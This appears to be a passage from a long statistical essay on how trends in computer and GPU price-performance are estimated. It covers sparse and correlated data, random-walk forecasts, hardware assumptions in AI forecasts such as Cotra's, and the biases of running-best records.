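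AI Impacts relied on the slower rate because Wikipedia had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had "on the order of hundreds". The count of hundreds is right for MIPS but not for FLOP/s. McCallum's list, which Sandberg and Bostrom used, has 296 entries from before 1990, but only 17 of them have both a price and a LINPACK speed. Only three of the 17 date from before 1983: the CDC 6600 (1964), the IBM 370/158 (1973) and the Cray-1 (1978).

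The dates of the observations may help explain why some published intervals are wider than others. In orders of magnitude per year, Sandberg and Bostrom's interval for FLOP/s is 2.3 times as wide as their interval for MIPS. If only the number of machines differed, the square-root rule would require five or six times as many machines behind the MIPS trend. Extra scatter could account for part of the difference, since they describe the LINPACK data as noisier.

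A growth rate fitted to the early LINPACK records alone is very uncertain. The Apple Macintosh's speed rounds to zero, which leaves 16 of the 17 machines. With prices adjusted for inflation, they give a tenfold time of 15 years, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 29 years. The CDC 6600 has a leverage of 68 percent in this fit. McCallum gives its price as $1 million, and using Wikipedia's current figure of $6.9 million instead shortens the tenfold time from 15 years to 10.6. Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years must therefore depend a good deal on faster growth after 1990, and it is a doubtful guide to the 1960s and 1970s.

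### The wrong computer for 1961

AI Impacts also had doubts about the Wikipedia table. Its researchers could not confirm the 2015 figure in about thirty minutes of trying, and the lowest prices they found were more than ten times as high. But correcting a tenfold error in that figure would only lengthen the average time for a tenfold improvement in price-performance over the whole 54 years from 3.9 to 4.2 years, and the entry for 1961 had a bigger problem.

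For years when no single machine could reach a billion FLOP/s, the table was supposed to give the cost of buying enough copies of a fast one. The entry for 1961 used the IBM 1620, a small scientific computer that worked on one decimal digit at a time and took 17.7 milliseconds per multiplication. A billion multiplications per second would have required about 17 million of them, costing $8.3 trillion in 2013 dollars.

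The 1620 was an odd choice. McCallum's list gives a price and a speed in MIPS for 18 machines from 1959 to 1961, and the 1620 is the slowest of them and has the fewest MIPS per dollar. IBM's 7030, known as Stretch, is the fastest and has the second-most MIPS per dollar, about 45 times as many as the 1620.

Wikipedia's editors later made Stretch the entry for 1961, according to AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015, later updated with the table of November 2017). Stretch took 2.4 microseconds for a multiplication, so one GFLOPS would have required about 2,400 machines, at a cost of $145.5 billion in 2013 dollars. That is 1/57 of the earlier figure. The change reduces the gain from 1961 to 1997 from 8.3 to 6.5 orders of magnitude and raises the average time for a tenfold gain in that period from 4.3 to 5.5 years.

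In a line fitted to all 15 entries of the 2017 table, the 1961 entry has a leverage of 65 percent. Replacing the IBM 1620 with the IBM Stretch in that entry lengthens the fitted time for a tenfold improvement from 3.8 to 4.2 years. The effect is smaller than in a fit to the years before 1997, because 12 of the 15 entries date from 2000 or later, a period of rapid growth.

### How much of the gap is due to sparse data

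Changing the computer used for 1961 removes half the gap between the two estimates, or 1.8 of the 3.6 orders of magnitude. Whether chance could explain the other half depends on the standard error of the difference between them. The 18 machines from 1959 to 1961 have a scatter of 0.54 orders of magnitude in MIPS per dollar. If FLOP/s per dollar scatters about as much, a gain calculated from one randomly chosen machine at each end of a period has a standard error of √2 × 0.54, or 0.76 orders of magnitude. The error in Sandberg and Bostrom's rate amounts to about 0.4 orders of magnitude over 36 years. Combining the two errors gives a standard error of about 0.87 for the difference.

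The original gap of 3.6 is more than four times this standard error, so sparse data alone are unlikely to explain it. The remaining gap of 1.9 is a little over twice the standard error, a difference that chance could produce, but not often.

Differences between the kinds of machine in the two datasets probably explain some of the remainder. Sandberg and Bostrom's trend describes single, off-the-shelf computers. The Wikipedia table goes from a $15 million Cray supercomputer in 1984 to clusters of Pentium Pro PCs in 1997, and the cost of a billion FLOP/s falls about a thousandfold between the two. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the type of machine matters a lot. In 2007 a small home-built cluster called Microwulf, which is also in the Wikipedia table, cost $48 per billion FLOP/s, while a Sun mainframe cost more than $496. A trend that starts with an expensive kind of machine and ends with a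 cheap one will overstate how fast the cost of computing fell for either kind.

The choice of machine mattered so much only because the data were sparse. The 1620 was the only entry for 1961 in the Wikipedia table, so it lowered the starting point by 1.8 orders of magnitude compared with Stretch. Among the 18 machines on McCallum's list, it lowers the average by about 0.06 orders of magnitude.

The table has changed again since 2017. It now starts with the ENIAC of 1945, at $22.6 trillion per billion FLOP/s in 2025 dollars, followed by Stretch in 1961 and the CDC 6600 in 1964. The old entry for the IBM 1620 is about half the ENIAC figure in the same dollars, which would imply that price-performance only about doubled in the first 16 years of electronic computing.

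From the ENIAC to the clusters of 1997, the gain is 8.6 orders of magnitude in 52 years, or tenfold every 6.1 years. The tenfold time before 1997 has thus risen from 4.3 to 5.5 to 6.1 years across the three versions of the table, and the last figure is close to the lower end of Sandberg and Bostrom's interval. That figure still depends on how the editors rated the ENIAC. They credit it with 385 operations per second, roughly its speed at multiplication, but it could do 5,000 additions per second. With the higher figure, the tenfold time would be 7.0 years.

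Two sources can also agree by accident. The current table puts the CDC 6600 at $2.3 billion per billion FLOP/s in 1964 dollars, and McCallum's figures give $2.1 billion. But the table divides a price of $6.9 million by a speed of 3 million FLOP/s, while McCallum's figures are a price of $1 million and a LINPACK speed of 0.48 million FLOP/s. The table's price is 6.9 times McCallum's and its speed is 6.3 times McCallum's, so the differences almost cancel.

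## Dependent observations, error bars and forecasts

Errors in computer price lists are often correlated, which violates the usual assumption that they are independent. A shop that overcharges for a graphics card one day will probably overcharge for it the next. If a dataset has the wrong speed for a chip, every price-performance figure for that chip is off in the same direction. Chips of one generation share a design and a manufacturing process, so a disappointing design puts all of them below the trend. A shortage raises the price of nearly every card. A list of thousands of records can therefore contain little more information than a handful of independent ones.

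### The effective sample size

Suppose that the records are evenly spaced in time and that the errors of neighbouring records have a correlation of r, the serial correlation. If the correlation fades to r² at two steps, r³ at three and so on, the variance of the average of n records is approximately

σ²/n × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = σ²/n × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n correlated records are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

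effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

At r = 0.9, 100 records count as 100 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5, independent records. In a long series, this dependence multiplies the variance of both the average and a fitted growth rate by (1 + r)/(1 − r), so it multiplies their standard errors by the square root of that factor.

| Serial correlation r | What 100 records count as | Standard error, relative to independent records |
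|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 6.2 |

A longer record increases the effective number of observations, but recording prices more often over the same period does not. If monthly prices have a serial correlation of 0.9, half-monthly prices have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.949, and 200 of them count as about 5 independent observations, the same as 100 monthly prices. Adding more cards on the same dates does not help either if a shortage has raised all their prices together.

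In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips had grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The trend is fitted to 12 quarterly points from 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. As a result, the first two quarters lie above the fitted line, the next six below it and the last four above it.

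In quarterly values recalculated from Epoch AI's sales table, the errors of neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.65, so the 12 quarters are equivalent to about 2.5 independent observations. Ordinary least squares, which treats the quarters as independent, gives an interval of 36 to 64 percent, almost the same as Epoch AI's bootstrap. Correcting for the serial correlation widens it to roughly 20 to 80 percent. That interval is probably still too narrow, because correlation estimates from short series tend to be too low.

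### AI Impacts' 38,138 street prices

For its 2020 study of GPU prices, AI Impacts copied 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from PassMark, a benchmark website. The prices run from March 2011 to January 2020 and seem to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. AI Impacts combined them with each chip's peak speed, taken from the hardware database TechPowerUp, and converted them to 2019 dollars. Cards occasionally sold very cheaply for a short time, apparently because a seller had only one or a few of them. To exclude these prices, AI Impacts dropped the cheapest 5 percent of the records in every ten-day period, then fitted an exponential trend to the best remaining value from each period.

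For 32-bit arithmetic, the price of a unit of speed fell about 13 percent a year, a rate at which it takes 17 years to fall tenfold. The bootstrap interval for that time is 16.3 to 18.1 years, which is surprisingly narrow for nine years of data.

The method reduces the 38,138 prices to one point every ten days, or about 320 points at most. These points are not independent, because the best card in one period is often still the best in the next, at nearly the same price. The published interval is about as wide as it would be for 320 independent points that typically lay 18 percent from the trend line. If the correlation between neighbouring points is 0.9, the standard error is 4.4 times as large and the interval runs from about 14 to 22 years.

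AI Impacts did not report a serial correlation, so the 0.9 is only an illustration. It implies that an error mostly fades after half a year, when the correlation is 0.15. The largest shock in the data lasted longer. GPU prices rose from 2017 into 2018, which AI Impacts attributes to demand from cryptocurrency miners. Ending the series in 2016, before this rise, only changes the estimated time for a tenfold improvement in price-performance from 17 to 16 years.

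For 16-bit arithmetic, the data from before the shock cover only 2015 and 2016, and AI Impacts' figures for those years conflict. It reports a fall of 14 percent a year and says this rate would give a tenfold fall in about 8 years, but at 14 percent a year a tenfold fall takes 15 years.

AI Impacts checked its PassMark prices against a larger set from the data-sharing site Kaggle, with 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018. The Kaggle set comes from three price-comparison sites and contains obvious errors, such as listings of very cheap FirePro S7150 cards in 2014, two years before the card came out. On a chart, the PassMark prices look roughly like a subset of the Kaggle prices, which AI Impacts takes as some evidence that they are correct. The match is evidence that PassMark copied shop prices accurately, but if both sets drew on the same shops, they share any problems with those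 shops' prices.

The trends agree less well than the charts do. The Kaggle data alone give a tenfold time of about 12 years, while the two sets together give about 16. Some of the difference may come from errors in the Kaggle data and the shorter period they cover.

### What the 16.3-to-18.1-year interval does not cover

Release prices gave a faster trend. Using the lowest release price recorded up to each date, AI Impacts found a tenfold improvement every 12.5 years from 2007 to 2020, or every 13.5 years starting from 2011. Both figures are outside the street-price interval. The 13.5-year trend differs from the 17-year street-price trend by 0.015 orders of magnitude per year, about ten times the standard error that the interval implies.

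Much of the gap may come from the starting point. In early 2011 the best-value card was the Radeon HD 5850, which had a release price of $259 but was selling for $184.90. The best street price per unit of speed was therefore about a quarter below the best release price per unit of speed. If the two series were equal in 2020, this initial difference alone would lower the street-price growth rate by about 0.015 orders of magnitude per year, enough to account for the whole gap.

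AI Impacts prefers the street prices because they are closer to what buyers paid. This is reasonable for someone buying a single card, but an AI company buys thousands at once, and neither series contains bulk prices. Over 20 years, the 13.5-year trend gives twice the gain of the 17-year trend, so the choice of price series matters far more than the sampling error.

The bootstrap also assumes the shape of the trend. AI Impacts found that a linear trend fitted the prices about as well as an exponential one. It chose the exponential based on other data, which showed that earlier progress in computing had been exponential. The exponential is also the better guess for a long forecast, because a falling linear trend eventually reaches a price of zero.

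PassMark's method of collecting prices is also unclear. If it recorded prices only after large changes, periods of volatile prices are overrepresented. The data also don't show how many cards were on offer at each price. Resampling cannot reveal these problems because every resample contains them.

Epoch AI raised a related objection that AI Impacts' trend for 16-bit multiply-add operations followed only the best chips and used nine data points, too few for confidence in the estimate.

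### Errors that fade and errors that accumulate

Serial correlation raises the more basic question of whether an error in price-performance ever fades. In the fixed-line model it does, so if this year's chips are 20 percent better than the trend, next year's should still lie on the old line, give or take a new error. Every machine therefore helps to locate the line.

The alternative is a random walk with drift:

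yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + g + shockₜ

Here y is the logarithm of price-performance and g is the underlying growth rate, or drift. Each year's growth starts from the previous year's level, so an unexpected 20 percent gain is permanent. This is plausible for technology, since engineers keep using a better manufacturing process once they have it.

In this model the best estimate of g is the average annual change. Over T years, that is

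[(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (y_T − y_T₋₁)] / T = (y_T − y₀) / T

All the values in between cancel, leaving only the first and last. If K is the standard deviation of the annual shocks, the standard error of g is K/√T. Monthly data would split each annual shock into twelve smaller ones with the same sum, so the standard error would not change.

A longer record helps less in the random-walk model than in the fixed-line model. With one machine a year, extending the record from 10 to 40 years cuts the standard error to half its original size in the random-walk model, compared with an eighth in the fixed-line model.

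A line fitted to Epoch AI's 12 quarters rises 49 percent a year. A random-walk model, which estimates growth from only the first and last quarters, gives about 40 percent, with a 90 percent interval of about 14 to 73 percent. The large gains of late 2024 and early 2025 came in a row, so even the random walk's shocks do not look independent.

Real hardware data contain both kinds of error. Two machines from the same year can differ 40-fold in value for reasons that have nothing to do with the next year's machines, and such differences average out. The level of the whole market may still wander. Several machines near each end of the record are then worth having, because a wrong price at an endpoint feeds straight into the growth rate. Data from the middle help to measure K, and so the error bars, but add almost nothing to the estimate of the rate. (Nagy and colleagues also allow for correlated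 errors in the long computer record.)

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random-walk model on the past costs of 53 technologies. Most are chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, memory chips, hard disks, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond picked a past date, estimated the trend from the five annual cost changes leading up to it, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts.

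If a forecaster estimates the drift from m annual changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the model gives

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate at one per year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. This error has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error by τ. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record.

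K is also an estimate. Measuring the squared error in units of the estimated K² increases its expected size by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). For a 20-year forecast from five changes (m = 5), this factor is 2 and the expected squared error is 2 × (20 + 400/5) = 200, so the typical error is about √200, or 14, times the estimated K.

The squared errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good years tending to follow good years. They added a term that carries a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year's change. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well at almost all horizons from 1 to 20 years. That value implies a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45, between successive annual changes.

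However, direct estimates of θ from individual technologies average only about 0.25, and that value makes the predicted errors too small. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over time.

The 6,391 forecasts are dependent because forecasts made in neighbouring years use mostly the same data. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by simulating the entire dataset thousands of times and repeating the forecasts on each simulated dataset. The model with θ = 0.63 passed this test, while the model with independent shocks clearly failed.

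They also found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fixed line, especially over short horizons. Forecasts kept improving with more history, up to 16 annual changes, the longest window they report in detail. Most of the series have too few points to test directly whether shocks are permanent, so the forecasting record is the best evidence available.

The test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

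A second forecasting method provides only a limited check on forecasts from trends over time. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares these trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two methods' errors have the same sign and a similar size in the great majority of cases.

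### Price-performance 20 years ahead

Over 20 years, Epoch AI's 2022 growth rate of 0.122 orders of magnitude per year gives a gain of 10^(20 × 0.122), or about 275 times. The ends of its interval, 0.111 and 0.134, give gains of about 170 and 480 times, which differ by less than a factor of three.

Estimates from published GPU studies vary far more than that. Epoch AI lists earlier estimates from 0.068 orders of magnitude per year, for AI Impacts' 32-bit trend, to 0.200, for a 2018 study by the research organisation Median Group. Over 20 years, those rates would multiply price-performance by about 23 and 10,000.

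Both ends of this range are uncertain. AI Impacts' preferred figure of 17 years corresponds to a rate of 0.059 rather than 0.068, which would lower the bottom of the range to 15 times. The Median Group corrected mistakes that Epoch AI found in its estimates, but Epoch AI does not say whether 0.200 is the corrected figure.

A third calculation uses Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. In natural logarithms, the size of the shocks, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of improvement. For GPUs improving at Epoch AI's rate, K is about 0.10 orders of magnitude. With fifteen years of data, the growth rate then has a standard error of 0.10/√15, or 0.026, more than four times the 0.006 implied by Epoch AI's interval. More GPUs from the same years would not reduce this error. The 95 percent interval for the growth rate is 0.07 to 0.17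 orders of magnitude per year, which means a tenfold improvement takes 6 to 14 years.

A 20-year forecast must also allow for future shocks. With m = 15 and τ = 20, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(20 + 400/15), or 0.69 orders of magnitude. If shocks carry over from year to year with θ = 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 0.94.

| Basis of the range | Gain in price-performance over 20 years |
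|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 95% interval for the growth rate | 170 to 480 times |
| Published GPU studies | 23 to 10,000 times |
| Random walk, independent shocks, 95% | 12 to 6,300 times |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63, 95% | 4 to 19,000 times |

The last two rows are rough because their shock sizes come from other technologies. Annual shocks for transistors were only about 60 percent as large as the formula predicts from the rate at which transistors improved. If the same is true of GPUs, the last range narrows to about 22 to 3,500 times. That is still far wider than the first range, which measures how precisely 470 chips determine a straight line and was not meant as a forecast.

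### What forecasters have assumed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy forecast the price of computation up to 2100 to estimate when companies could afford to train a transformative AI system. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, which means price-performance improves by 0.120 orders of magnitude per year, or 256-fold in 20 years. Epoch AI's later figure of 0.122 is almost identical.

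Cotra chose the number by judgment rather than by fitting a line. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the reasoning from her report. Cotra thought the slower growth from 2008 to 2018 was probably more informative than older data and a likely sign of diminishing returns. But faster growth had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to extrapolate from the slow decade over a period several times as long. She expected some extra gains from chips designed for AI, and described her hardware forecasts as the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates.

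The starting level was the first thing that needed correcting. By 2022 Cotra had concluded that a newer chip offered 2 to 3 times as much performance per dollar as the one she had used, that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and that developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes multiply computation per dollar by 6 to 14. At her growth rate, a tenfold gain takes 8.3 years, so the error in the starting level was equivalent to about eight years of progress.

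Forecasters who share a source also make dependent errors. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated future hardware prices. Their median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 4.1 years, or a 29-fold gain in 20 years. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many had relied on the same outdated Wikipedia article, which was cited in the question. In 2023 Hadshar judged that both the superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts of the starting level were already wrong, though Cotra's was less so.

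Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on hardware prices and went wrong mainly by underestimating progress in algorithms. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argues that the model is overconfident because it uses a single fixed halving time instead of a distribution.

Some later models don't assume a fixed halving time. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, hardware improves in response to research effort, and each further gain takes more effort than the last.

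*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with about one order of magnitude of uncertainty. It also sets a ceiling of 10²³, based on the physical limit on conventional chips' energy efficiency, the price of electricity and a ten-year chip life. This ceiling is five orders of magnitude above the starting value, so even the largest gain in the published GPU studies, 10,000-fold, would stay below it.

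Other forecasts still use a single rate. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projects that chip efficiency will improve 1.35-fold a year. Efficiency here means performance per unit of chip area, but Dean's cost estimates fall at the same rate, from $50,000 for the equivalent of one H100 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. The online forecast *Slowdown After 2028* uses 1.39-fold a year after inflation and checks it against two generations of Nvidia systems, which give 1.42. Those systems are two years apart, so a 10 percent error in one price would change that result to about 1.35 or 1.49. Dean and *Slowdown After 2028* both took their rates from Epoch AI, so their agreement doesn't independently support either rate.

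Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives the newer rate of 1.49-fold a year. The next table extends each rate over 20 years, although Epoch AI does not project its three-year trend that far.

| Forecast or estimate | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.073 | 29 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.120 | 256 times |
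| Dean, 2025 | 0.130 | 400 times |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 0.143 | 720 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 0.173 | 2,900 times |

Only the 2026 estimate, of the five estimates, includes an interval for the rate itself. Its 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent a year implies 20-year gains of about 470 to 25,000 times. Neither range is corrected for the serial correlation between quarters. The choice of rate matters much less for forecasts over a few years. After three years, forecasts using Cotra's rate and the 2026 rate differ by a factor of 1.4.

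## Trends drawn through the best machine on record

Many studies fit their trend only to record-setting machines. The researcher sorts the machines by date and keeps each one only if it offers more computing speed per dollar than every earlier machine. The result is a running best, or a running minimum if the chart shows prices. Koh and Magee's long series of record machines is an example. Other studies use the best machine of each month or year, even if an older one was better.

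Of the five small computers from McCallum's list, only the Osborne-1 is left out of the running best, because it offered less speed per dollar than the Altair had six years earlier. Leaving it out raises the fitted time for a tenfold improvement in speed per dollar from 5.1 to 5.6 years.

Drawing a trend through the best machine on record suits anyone interested in large purchases, because a company that needs ten thousand chips looks for the best value on the market, however many bad deals are also on sale. It also saves work, because whoever compiles the data can leave out ordinary machines without changing the result. The investor Steve Jurvetson relies on this in a popular chart covering 128 years, published in steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024). He writes that there are "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel made in the past 15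 years.

But the compiler does have to find the best machine, and a short list is more likely to miss it than a long one.

### How a growing list creates progress

Suppose that computers never improve. Every year the makers sell the same mix of good and bad deals, and the logarithms of price-performance follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ. If a compiler records n machines a year at random, the best of them will on average lie above the market average by

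σ × m(n), where m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under it to the left of x. The factor n is there because any of the n machines could be the best, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the others all fall below x. The integral has no simple solution for large n. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives Python code for the expected gap between the best and the worst machine, which is twice m(n), and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists m(n) for every n up to 200.

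The next table uses a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.54 found among McCallum's machines from 1959 to 1961.

| Machines recorded per year | m(n) | Expected lead of the best over the average, orders of magnitude | The same lead as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 8.6 |
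| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 18 |

If the list grows from 2 machines a year to 100, the expected best rises by 0.97 orders of magnitude, even though the market hasn't changed. Over 30 years, that adds about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year to the trend. If the real rate is 0.12, the apparent time for a tenfold improvement would fall from 8.3 years to 6.6. A line fitted to all the machines doesn't have this problem, because a larger random sample makes the average more precise without raising its expected value.

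Real lists have grown less than this. McCallum's list has 2 or 3 machines a year for the 1950s and about 15 a year from 1980 to 2003. Going from 2 to 15 raises the expected best by 0.59 orders of magnitude, which is 0.016 a year when spread over the time between the midpoints of the two periods. That is about 9 percent of the growth rate Sandberg and Bostrom found by fitting all the machines.

The bias reverses when a list includes fewer machines in later years. Nordhaus's 2002 draft has about eight machines a year for 1990 to 1994 and one a year for 1998 to 2002. With the same scatter, the expected best of each year would fall by 0.71 orders of magnitude relative to the market over about eight years. Plotting each year's best machine from that draft would make progress appear slower by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, which could easily be mistaken for the end of a trend.

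### The steep start of a running best

A running best also compares each new machine with all the earlier ones, so it climbs even when coverage is constant and machines aren't improving. Someone who records two machines a year will have recorded 60 after 30 years, and without any progress in the market, the best of those 60 is still expected to be 0.88 orders of magnitude better than the best of the first two.

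Krug's *Records in a changing world* explains why such a climb slows down. If machines aren't improving, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has only a 1/n chance of setting a record. If they are improving, new records keep coming at a steady rate.

Krug gives a formula for scatter that follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. If g is the real growth rate and b is 0.78 times the standard deviation of the scatter, the share of years with a new record is 1 − e^(−g/b). With a standard deviation of 0.5 and growth of 0.12, a new record occurs in 26 percent of years, or about one year in four.

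The size of the initial climb follows from the same distribution. The best of N machines has the same distribution as a single machine, shifted up by b × ln N. A machine that is k years old is behind by g × k, so it has the same chance of being the best as a fraction e^(−gk/b) of a new machine. Adding up these fractions for all past years gives

1 + e^(−g/b) + e^(−2g/b) + … = 1 / (1 − e^(−g/b)) = 3.8

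An established running best is therefore as good as the best of 3.8 years' worth of new machines, but in its first year it is the best of only one year's worth. The difference is b × ln 3.8, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude, and four fifths of it appears within the first five years. After about ten years, the running best rises at the true rate if coverage stays the same.

The Gumbel case shows how hard it is to correct for coverage afterwards. If the number of recorded machines grows by a factor of a each year, the yearly best shifts up by b × ln a each year, exactly as it would if every machine improved at that rate. Someone who has only the records cannot tell growth in coverage from improvement in the machines. The longer upper tail also makes the bias larger. Going from 2 machines a year to 100 adds 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 0.97.

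*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) studied 171 series of records, from computing power to the largest pumpkins, and looked more closely at marathons. The course record in New York fell 15 percent in its first five years and only another 5 percent over the next 40. The times of each year's top 100 finishers show much that the course record does not. The runners were improving quickly and finishing closer together in the early 1980s, and later the gap between the winners and the rest of the top 100 widened.

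### AI Impacts' release prices

AI Impacts' 2020 study of GPU prices seems to show this steep start. It took its release prices mostly from Wikipedia's lists and searches for popular cards. The running minimum of the release price per unit of 32-bit speed, sampled every ten days, fell steeply until late 2007. AI Impacts attributed this fall to missing data, because the first card on its list was probably not the cheapest at the time. It left that first point out when it estimated that the price fell tenfold every 12.5 years, or about 17 percent a year.

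Dropping the point was reasonable, but the next few records could have the same problem. At 17 percent a year, the price falls by about one order of magnitude between late 2007 and January 2020. If the best card on the list in late 2007 was still 0.2 orders of magnitude worse than the best card on sale, about a fifth of that fall would be spurious.

AI Impacts tested the recent end of the series. The best card it knew of dated from 2017 and cost $0.03 per billion operations per second. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a better one, and after two months nobody had claimed the money. The reward was small, but this kind of test suits a running best, since a single better card would have changed the result. AI Impacts reports no such search for 2007.

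Sampling every ten days gives a record that stands for a long time far more weight in the fitted line than one beaten after a month. No card on the list beat the 2017 record before the data ended in January 2020, so the same price appears roughly 70 to 110 times.

### Why Epoch AI's top GPUs improved more slowly

In Epoch AI's data, the 57 top GPUs, the best value of each month, doubled in price-performance every 2.95 years, against 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs. Coverage that improves over time should have the opposite effect, making the best machines appear to improve faster than the average one. The gap between the two rates is 0.020 orders of magnitude a year, so over 15 years the top chips lost about half of their lead over the average chip. Over 20 years, the slower rate gives a gain of 110 times instead of 275.

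Epoch AI calls the difference statistically significant, and 2.46 years does lie outside the interval for the top GPUs, which runs from 2.54 to 3.52. But the 2.46 is itself an estimate. If both rates are uncertain and their errors are independent, the difference is 1.9 standard errors, right at the usual threshold. (The errors are not really independent, since the 57 chips are also among the 470.)

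Thinning coverage could produce such a gap. The interval for the full sample implies a scatter of about 0.5 orders of magnitude, if the chips' dates are spread evenly. Epoch AI also picked the fastest chip of each month, regardless of price, and again got 57 chips. This suggests that 57 months have at least one recorded chip, with an average of eight each. For thinning coverage to lower the monthly best by 0.3 orders of magnitude over the period, the number of chips per month would have to fall from about 12 to 4. That is possible, because Epoch AI merged two datasets published in 2018 and 2019 into a list that runs to 2021, so the last years may well be sparse. Epoch AI could not publish the merged data, so outsiders can't count the chips in each month.

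Selecting the top chip from each month could also affect the trend. If only one chip is on record for a month, it counts as a top chip even if its price-performance was poor. A month with 20 chips counts 20 times in the full sample but only once among the top chips, so the two trends would differ if progress was faster in some years than in others.

Alternatively, the difference may be real, with ordinary chips catching up with the best ones. Prices are probably not the main cause, because the gap is nearly as large for speed alone. The fastest chip of each month improved by 0.112 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.130 for all chips. Catching up and thinning coverage would both produce this pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart. Given these figures, though, growing coverage is unlikely to have inflated the top-GPU trend by much.

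### The cheapest memory so far

McCallum also compiled long lists of memory and disk prices, and others have turned the memory list into a running minimum. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) notes that each year's value is the cheapest price recorded up to that year. The version in Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) has prices for only five years before 1973, but for every year from 1973 to 2023.

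McCallum's raw lists are already selective. In a note reproduced in Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024), he says the disks are generally the lowest-priced ones he found at the time. Nobody can calculate the coverage bias exactly without knowing how many prices he looked through to find each disk.

For the long-run trend in memory, the bias hardly matters. AI Impacts (2020) found that the price of a gigabyte fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, a total fall of more than 12 orders of magnitude. Gigabytes from different makers are also close substitutes, so their prices should scatter less than those of whole computers. With a scatter of 0.1 orders of magnitude, going from 2 prices a year to 100 would lower the expected minimum by only 0.19 orders of magnitude. Since 2010, however, a tenfold fall has taken about 14 years, and at that pace the same difference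 equals 2.7 years of progress.

A more serious drawback is that a cheapest-so-far series cannot rise, so it would show a flat line for the 2026 surge in memory prices. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, David Shim's continuation of McCallum's lists, avoids this by giving the cheapest new memory module on Amazon in each month since mid-2024. Shim also publishes the number of listings behind each monthly minimum, which is needed to estimate coverage bias. The switch from McCallum's own searches to automated Amazon records could still create a jump in 2024 unrelated to the market.

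### When an error sets the record

The lowest price on a list is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose that one record in a hundred understates the price tenfold. The chance that a year contains at least one such error is then 2 percent if it has two machines and 63 percent if it has 100. A tenfold error will often make an ordinary machine the best of its year, and that machine may remain the running best for years. Shim excludes refurbished drives, relabelled drives and multi-packs from the disk series, all of which could otherwise be mistaken for the cheapest new drive.

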